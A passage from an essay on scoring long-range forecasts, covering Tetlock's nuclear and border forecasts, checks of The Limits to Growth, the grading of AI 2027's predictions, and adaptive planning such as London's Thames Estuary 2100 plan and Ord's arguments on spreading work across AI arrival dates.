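| Total | −1.71 | −1.71 |

The two forecasters have the same total score, but their separate scores show that one understood the weapons programme and the other the politics. A reader could have started to tell them apart well before 2006, as the regime survived. However, many conditional questions are never scored.

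### The record of long-range forecasting

Long-range forecasters would need early tests less if they could show a good track record. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such a record on behalf of Open Philanthropy, searching for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioning another. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

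Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. A 1980 forecast of world population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, about 4% above Roodman's figure of 6.1 billion. Whether that counts as a success depends on how confident the forecaster was and what margin of error she allowed. Muehlhauser found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. For other predictions, such as the number of cities with more than a million people in 2000, he couldn't get reliable figures for the right year.

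Forecasters can also look accurate by answering easy questions. To allow for this, a grader needs a baseline, such as an extrapolation of the existing trend, and most of the old exercises didn't include one. Forecasters had little reason to try hard either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the results. His review therefore shows that people had hardly tested long-range forecasting, not that it fails.

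The study by Tetlock and colleagues, which Muehlhauser's page cites in an update, is a much better test. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He asked both groups which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion. He also asked the 1997 group whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. He picked things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

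The main measure of error was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the 25-year results from Tetlock and colleagues.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Error of experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
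| Error of other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Error from giving every case the actual rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error from always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Average probability experts gave to changes that happened | 72% | 37% |
| Average probability others gave to them | 52% | 41% |

Both groups did better than someone who knew in advance how often change would happen but not where. Experts on nuclear weapons did better still. They also gave lower probabilities to countries that never got the bomb, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation more often. Tetlock calls their performance the surprise finding in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Experts on borders had no advantage, and with longer forecasts, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

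The difference may arise because the engineering needed for a bomb is far better understood than the politics that change borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts, such as whether the country has an active programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or strikes could stop it. If so, long-range skill may depend on knowing a few durable causes, which would suit forecasters who rely more on mechanisms than on trends.

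The study is small, though. It had 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The events they had to foresee came from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy ones in a placid period of history.

They also show how much a ranking can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, and the experts' log score was −0.09, better than the others' −0.21. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored −3.21 and the others −2.63, putting the experts second. Nobody can tell from this one outcome whether the experts were right about the risk or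 lucky.

One reason to prefer the log score for disasters is that it separates small probabilities more clearly than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% has 0.81, so the two look almost equally bad. Their log scores are −4.61 and −2.30, a gap that reflects the tenfold difference in their probabilities.

A grader can check whether a person's forecasts are coherent before the outcome is known. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years, and has no reason to think the risk will change, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, most forecasters whose five-year figure was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. They report that the nuclear experts came closest to the right figures, but expertise wasn't a statistically significant predictor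 in their regression. Incoherent forecasts contain a mistake, but this study is only weak evidence that coherent ones are more accurate.

Newer research gives little reason to think discussion can replace scoring. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run risk from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

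Most AI forecasts scored so far have been short-range, and they have missed in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Respondents expected the best AI system to score 88% on a well-known programming test by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they actually earned.

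### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

Researchers have spent more than fifty years checking *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome. The report used a computer model called World3, in which population and industrial capital each feed their own growth. More people have more children, and more capital produces more output to invest. Pollution and limited land and resources constrain this growth. In the "business as usual" scenario, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting scarce resources, which leaves less for food, services and new investment. Output then falls, followed by population.

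*The Limits to Growth* presented twelve scenarios and said they were not predictions. It used them to show how the system behaves, and its general claim was that growth would stop before 2100 without major changes in society. Some critics later dismissed the book because resources hadn't run out by 1990, but *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) points out that the book never claimed they would.

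In three papers between 2008 and 2014, Graham Turner compared data with three of the 1972 scenarios and found that business as usual fitted best. Herrington then used a 2004 version of the model, with four scenarios and ten variables, and counted how often each scenario was the closest fit. She counted a tie for every scenario involved, and two variables fitted none of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumption | What ends growth | Times closest to the data |
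|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Scarce resources, then collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution, then collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | The cost of the technology, with a milder decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, and a decision to limit industrial output | Deliberate choice, without a decline | 3 |

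The two leading scenarios barely diverge before 2020, so the data provided little basis for choosing between them, even though only one ends in collapse. Both put the 2020 population about 5% below the actual figure. Herrington accepted a scenario's values if they were within 20% of the data, a range much wider than most of the gaps between scenarios.

Measurements taken before the turning point can do little to distinguish scenarios whose curves are still close together. Suppose measurements have a standard error of 10% and a new one falls exactly on one scenario's curve. If the rival curve is 2% away, the measurement favours the first scenario by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. If the curves are 30% apart, the ratio is about 90. Decades of close agreement before the turning point can therefore distinguish the scenarios less well than one good measurement after it. Von Foerster's population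 curve fitted well for thirty years before it failed.

The comparison also lacks a scenario in which growth continues. Herrington concludes that the two best-fitting scenarios point to a halt in growth within about a decade, but growth stops in all four, so her data couldn't be evidence against a halt. A plain extrapolation of 1990 trends might have done as well up to 2020, and it is the baseline Muehlhauser would have wanted.

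Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit the data. They used a program to vary 35 of the model's constants, which cut the average error by 18% compared with business as usual. The recalibrated model still collapses because of scarce resources, and the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks about fifty years later than in business as usual.

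Adjusting so many constants should be expected to improve the fit, so the improvement is weak evidence for the forecast, and the fit for human welfare got worse. Some of the new values are also implausible. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, and the time pollution takes to do harm rose from 20 years to more than 110.

Nebel and colleagues warn that their version of the model is valid only while the curves are rising, and that nobody should rely on its timing of the peak. They still cite recent falls in measures of education and welfare, and a rise in the death rate in 2020, as consistent with the model. But the pandemic would have produced the same figures even if growth were nowhere near its limits.

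Turner concluded that the world was following the business-as-usual scenario, Herrington that it was following one of two others, and Nebel and colleagues that it is somewhere between the two business-as-usual versions. They used different editions of the model and different measures of fit. One would expect the answers to change like this if the data aren't yet enough to tell the scenarios apart.

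### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains much more that critics can check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated a *pace*, or how fast it moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value around October, after about six months, for a pace of roughly a third.

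Overall, the measured quantities advanced at an estimated 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, and computing power was mostly on schedule. Scores on the programming test were well behind. The scenario predicted that they would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but they reached only 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace to recalculate the scenario's remaining dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, so the process would begin in late 2027 and, by the same arithmetic, end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the process to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes that the measured quantities keep the same relation to the final event, which Lifland and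 Mechanize disagree about.

Pace also doesn't score anyone's forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. A pace of 65% shows that events progressed more slowly than the scenario, but not how much probability Kokotajlo had given to slower paths.

The headline figure depends heavily on the graders' own choices. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is a reasonable argument, but they made it after seeing the results. For METR's time horizon, the pace was 1.04 relative to a typical run of their own model and 0.66 relative to their published curve, which contained an error.

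The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up software research, partly because the forecasters revised their starting point. After *AI 2027* appeared, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the forecasters then decided their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 times normal speed and now think the true rise was from 1.0 to 1.2. The speedup would have grown by the predicted 0.2, but graders measuring from the original 1.2 would record almost no progress.

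Judging the qualitative predictions leaves even more room for opinion. The paper rates most of them as on schedule. One prediction was that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024. The paper lists a 2025 incident, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", as a potential counterexample, but leaves open whether it counts, because users had partly prompted it. A ruling from an outside judge with nothing at stake would be more convincing.

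They also published evidence that counted against them, including the alternative averages, the error in the graph and a spreadsheet of every prediction. Later figures look better for the scenario. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that, since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions and company valuations had caught up. The group has since moved its own dates earlier.

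The *AI 2027* team named in advance some of the figures they would watch next. Their scenario has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and a typical run of their model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. But they doubted that these results would settle whether the rapid change would begin in 2027.

### Telling a revision from a rescue

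Forecasters have to revise their models to correct mistakes, so a revision isn't necessarily cheating. Tetlock and colleagues judge revisions by a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers protect a core belief by adjusting the assumptions around it. By this test, the adjustments are legitimate if they lead to new discoveries, and a bad sign if they only explain away failures.

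A forecaster can revise a forecast fairly if she states the revision in advance. Suppose she gives a transition a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and adds that a long recession would cut this to 30%. If there is a recession and no transition, her score on the conditional question is ln 0.7, or −0.36. If she thinks of the recession only afterwards, her score is ln 0.4, or −0.92, based on her original 60%. The recession may explain the miss in both cases, but only in the first would she have scored worse if the transition had arrived despite it.

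The change should also reduce confidence in the model. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps agree beforehand on how much credibility each would lose if the result favoured the other. Suppose sceptics of long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that a new study will find a large advantage for experts, and optimists give it 50%. The optimists' credibility relative to the sceptics' would rise by a factor of 5 if the study finds one, and the sceptics' relative credibility would rise by a factor of 1.8 if it doesn't. Outside reviewers would then mark down anyone who refused to accept the agreed loss without offering a testable reason. Their marks would be partly subjective, but the worst offenders should be easy to spot.

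Finally, the revised model should make predictions that the old one didn't, including some that can be checked soon. If the revision only moves the date back, it explains the missed forecast but adds no other predictions.

By these standards, the lower starting estimate for *AI 2027* holds up fairly well. *AI 2027* had not announced the change beforehand, but it made the change because of an outside experiment and counted it as a miss when grading its own forecast. The revised forecast gives later dates, which could also prove wrong.

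The revisions to World3 do less well. In 2000 Jorgen Randers, an original author, accepted that fossil fuels had turned out more plentiful than the business-as-usual scenario assumed, and argued that pollution would end growth instead. The 1972 book already included that scenario, so he didn't invent it to save the forecast. But Nebel and colleagues have since moved the cause back to resources, and both revisions still forecast collapse. If plentiful resources are taken to mean a collapse from pollution, and slow pollution is taken to mean a collapse from scarce resources, neither measurement alone can count against collapse. A supporter could fix this by naming a level of industrial output per person that no collapse scenario allows in 2035, and agreeing to give up those scenarios if the world exceeds it.

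## Acting before the timing is settled

The sea is rising at London, but nobody knows how fast it will rise over the rest of the century. The city's flood planners may have to commit billions of pounds before they know when it will reach a given level.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that close against storm surges and very high tides. Its designers meant it to last until 2030 and to protect against a flood with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. If planners built a replacement that proved too low or unnecessary, they could not recover the money.

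In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan that sets the order of the next defences and leaves their dates open to revision. The agency revised the plan in 2023.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
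| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

Physical limits determine the dates. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the limit for the first step, which is to raise the downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place. Builders should do this once the one-in-1,000-year water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, passes 5.24 metres above the national reference height. If the sea rises faster than expected, they should start earlier, but at the same water level.

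The barrier's own limit depends on how often it closes. Frequent closures leave engineers too little time for maintenance, and the Environment Agency warns that the gates may then become less reliable. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* gives the agency's limit as 50 closures a year. Carbon Brief explains that this is an average over time, so one stormy winter isn't a reason to replace the barrier. Raising the walls upstream delays reaching the limit, because the agency can let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

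The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes how the agency checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The indicators include the condition of the defences and the number of homes in the estuary, and the agency also tracks sea level projections. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports that the sea rose by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that by the ten-year review the rise was in line with the plan and gave no reason to change the 2070 date.

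Two other deadlines were still brought forward, by 10 and 15 years. The upstream walls needed earlier work because the barrier was closing more often, and the Environment Agency moved up the choice of a new barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, planning the downstream work will take 10 to 15 years, whereas the 2012 plan had allowed five. A wrong estimate of how long the response takes can shift a decision as much as a wrong forecast of the change itself, though forecasters tend to focus on the change.

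In 2012 the Environment Agency preferred two options, upgrading the existing Thames Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the alternatives had become more similar, so the agency kept all seven options open. Delaying the choice makes sense only if the options remain available, and the agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* includes the cost of securing land for future defences.

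The 2070 date is now in doubt as well. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that officials think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it is closing more often than they anticipated. They expect 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build, so one approved in 2040 might not be ready until 2070, at least ten years too late. With a 30-year build, the agency would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and would have had to start in 2020 to finish by 2050. Thirty years is the longest estimate, and the agency says only that it is assessing its options. But if both estimates are right, the agency needs to decide now, although the plan allows another 14 years.

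### Working out when to start

A simpler example shows how the start date depends on the rate of change. Suppose a town's sea wall will stay high enough until the sea rises another 0.5 metres. At 5 mm a year that will take 100 years, and at 15 mm a year it will take about 33.

| Rate of rise | Margin lasts | Latest start if building takes 15 years | Latest start if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
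| 5 mm a year | 100 years | Year 85 | Year 70 |
| 15 mm a year | 33 years | Year 18 | Year 3 |

If building takes 15 years, the town can safely spend the first decade measuring. Suppose the yearly average sea level varies by about 30 mm for reasons unrelated to the trend. Ten years of readings would then give the rate with a standard error of about 3 mm a year, which is small enough to distinguish a rise of 5 mm a year from one of 15. If building takes 30 years, the town has only three years of readings before it must decide, and the standard error is about 21 mm a year, which is too large to distinguish the two rates reliably.

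Shortening the lead time is often cheaper than improving the forecast. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) reports that planning and building the first Thames defences took 30 years after the flood of 1953. Work on the barrier itself began only in 1974, and much of the delay came from choosing a site and a design. A town that chose a site, designed a barrier and obtained permission now could wait much longer before paying for construction.

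The town could also start building when the wall's remaining margin falls to a set level. During a 15-year project, the sea rises 75 mm at the slow rate and 225 mm at the fast rate. If the town waits until only 75 mm remain and the rise then speeds up to 15 mm a year, the wall becomes too low after five years, ten years before the new defence is ready. Starting at 225 mm avoids this, but if the sea keeps rising slowly, the town will build 30 years earlier than it needed to. At 3% interest, paying for the defence 30 years early makes it about 2.4 times as expensive in today's money. Measuring the rate as well as the level lets the town avoid some of that cost, though the rate could still change suddenly.

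### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues turned this kind of planning into a general method, *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, in 2013. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists it among methods for *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people don't know or can't agree on the right model or probabilities. Water planners have used these methods most.

The planners first state what they need to achieve, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below one in 1,000. For each possible action, they then work out the conditions under which it would stop achieving that, which Haasnoot and colleagues call an *adaptation tipping point*. They use scenarios only after that, to estimate when those conditions would occur. The town's results might look like this.

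| Defence | Works until the sea has risen by | At 5 mm a year | At 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | 0.5 m | Year 100 | Year 33 |
| Raised wall | 0.8 m | Year 160 | Year 53 |
| New barrier | 2.0 m | Year 400 | Year 133 |

Next they draw every workable sequence of actions on a chart that looks like a metro map. Stations mark the points where one action stops working and the town can change to another. They compare the sequences on cost and side effects and look for early steps that would block later ones. Raising the wall, for example, might encourage people to build houses on the only good site for a barrier.

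Finally, the planners choose a preferred sequence, carry out the first step and any cheap preparations for later ones, and select signposts that will tell them when to move on. The order of the defences is the same at both rates of rise, so they can settle the plan before they know the dates. The signposts must give more warning than the lead time of the next step. Someone must also be willing to act on the warning, because a trigger written into a plan doesn't oblige a government to provide £20 billion.

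### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed *robust decision making*, in which analysts start from a proposed plan and look for futures where it would fail. They leave the probabilities until the end, whereas in an ordinary analysis they would settle the probabilities first and then pick the plan that does best on average.

1. The analysts list some plans, the things nobody knows (such as the rate of sea-level rise and the cost of building) and a measure of success.
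2. A computer model tries each plan in hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. A plan might fail mainly when the sea rises by more than 12 mm a year and construction takes more than 20 years.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
5. They work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice, and the decision-makers judge whether they are that likely.

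Suppose the town tests three plans against two futures instead of thousands. The costs are in billions of pounds and include flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a barrier now | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Raise the wall and watch | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Do nothing until forced to | 2 | 60 | 40 |

If p is the probability of a fast rise, raising the wall costs 6 + 18p on average and doing nothing costs 2 + 58p. Raising the wall is cheaper than doing nothing if p is above 10%, and cheaper than building the barrier now if p is below 78%. An official who thinks a fast rise is 15% likely and one who thinks it is 70% likely can therefore agree to raise the wall.

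The method's weakness is that the computer can only test futures that somebody thought to include. If analysts cap sea-level rise at 15 mm a year, they won't discover what happens at 30 mm. Choosing the ranges is partly a judgment about probability, even if nobody states one.

### Minimising regret or maximising expected value

The last column of the table uses a different rule for choosing a plan. A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future. If the sea rises slowly, building the barrier costs £18 billion more than doing nothing. If the sea rises fast, the barrier is the cheapest plan, so its largest regret is £18 billion. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the plan with the smallest largest regret, which is raising the wall. Maximising expected value gives the same answer when p is between 10% and 78%. If p is only 5%, the two rules disagree,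 because doing nothing has the lowest expected cost, at £4.9 billion against £6.9 billion for raising the wall.

Ord says that one common mistake people make with AI timelines is choosing the plan that minimises regret. They imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless, and they don't want to feel like a "chump". He replies that this feeling doesn't mean the decision was wrong given what they knew. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

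This is a good argument against making choices to avoid a feeling, but the formal rule, minimax regret, often leads to Ord's conclusion. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, while a slow project is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. Compared with the better choice in hindsight, choosing the slow project loses at most 1, while choosing the quick project can lose 9. Minimax regret recommends the slow project because it also counts the regret of having been too cautious, which people who fear looking foolish tend to forget.

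The rule would still recommend the slow project if AI were 99% certain to arrive early, when the slow project's expected value is only 0.1. Adding an option that the rule doesn't select can also change which plan it does select. Suppose plan A is worth 8 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, and plan B is worth 4 and 5. The largest regrets are 3 for A and 4 for B, so the rule selects A. If we add plan C, worth 0 and 9, the largest regrets become 7 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. The rule now selects B, even though A and B are worth the same as before.

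The case for using regret is strongest when the planner doesn't trust her probabilities. Calculating expected value requires a probability, and forecasts of distant transitions can shift by decades when someone rewords the question or changes the formula. If the town's experts put the chance of a fast rise anywhere from 2% to 30%, and nobody can say why one figure is better than another, a planner maximising expected value would do nothing at the bottom of the range and raise the wall over most of it, so the official who picks the probability effectively picks the plan. Minimax regret at least guarantees that the town will pay no more than £4 billion above the lowest possible cost in either future. This is useful when someone must make an irreversible decision once, on behalf of people who disagree.

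She can combine the two rules by comparing expected costs across the whole range of probabilities she finds credible. If the true probability is 2%, raising the wall costs £3.2 billion more on average than doing nothing, but if it is 30%, raising the wall costs £8 billion less. Wrongly raising the wall would therefore cost less than wrongly doing nothing. This approach uses the little she knows about the probabilities, which minimax regret ignores, without requiring her to know them exactly. It also leaves most of Ord's criticism intact, since a 99% probability of early arrival would still strongly affect the decision.

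### Spreading work over possible arrival dates

Ord argues that people should prepare for AI to arrive either early or late. In his volcano example, a town that may have only a year needs an evacuation plan, because it can't build earthworks to divert the lava in that time. But if it only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes ten years later, it will have wasted years it could have spent building the earthworks. Waiting for the experts to agree won't help either, because they probably won't agree about AI until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

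*Broad Timelines* recommends hedging against AI arriving early, which means devoting a larger share of work to early dates than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. It argues that governments and academics do too little of this. It suggests that AI safety specialists may do too much, and may in effect be betting on early arrival, though this is uncertain because nobody can see all their work.

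The other half of the portfolio is projects that take years to produce results, such as starting a research field or rising through a government department. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to be written, published and widely read. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later, so the risk of early arrival is a poor reason to abandon it.

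A book goes on having influence for years, so an arrival in year seven would also destroy much of its value. A quick project with equally lasting effects would lose value in the same way, so if the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the slow project is still worth 80% as much as an otherwise equal quick one.

Ord gave his one-in-five estimate in March 2026. Forecasts made after METR's report in November predicted much earlier dates. The next table shows how good a five-year project has to be, compared with the best quick alternative, under different forecasts.

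| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the project keeps | How many times better it must be than the quick one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |

So the argument still holds after a large change in the forecast if the project would do ten times as much good, but not if it would do twice as much. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

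Some projects are that good. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord chose this example knowing it had succeeded, and an estimate of what a new organisation will achieve should include the many that never grew. A slow project can also fail because the world has changed for other reasons. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies may lead in AI, public opinion may be very different, and nobody can say who will be in power in America. He concludes that people planning for late dates should rely less on the details of today's politics and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power.

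Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise in one. Someone who already advises a minister might concentrate on the next two years, and a student with a talent for research might finish her doctorate.

### Whether early arrival deserves most of the effort

The main objection to slow projects is that an extra person matters more where few others are working. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, when 100 people will have worked on making it safe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, when 1,000 will have. If each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, the value of one more person is proportional to the probability divided by the number of people, which is 0.2/100, or 0.002, for early arrival and 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008, for late arrival. The extra person does two and a half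 times as much good by preparing for early arrival, even though it is less likely.

Ord accepts that this multiplier is real and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But it shrinks as more people prepare for early arrival. Once 250 people are doing so, one more is worth 0.2/250, or 0.0008, the same as for late arrival, and anyone after that should prepare for late arrival. The objection therefore justifies moving people towards preparing for early arrival up to some point, which Ord suspects the specialists have already passed.

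The calculation also counts each person preparing for late arrival as one more worker among a thousand, but slow projects can increase the number of workers. A teacher who starts now and brings ten additional people into the field in time for a late arrival is worth 10 × 0.0008, or 0.008, four times as much as the first extra person preparing for early arrival. Someone whose only slow option is to join a large existing team can't multiply her effect this way, so the objection still applies to her until the early work has enough people.
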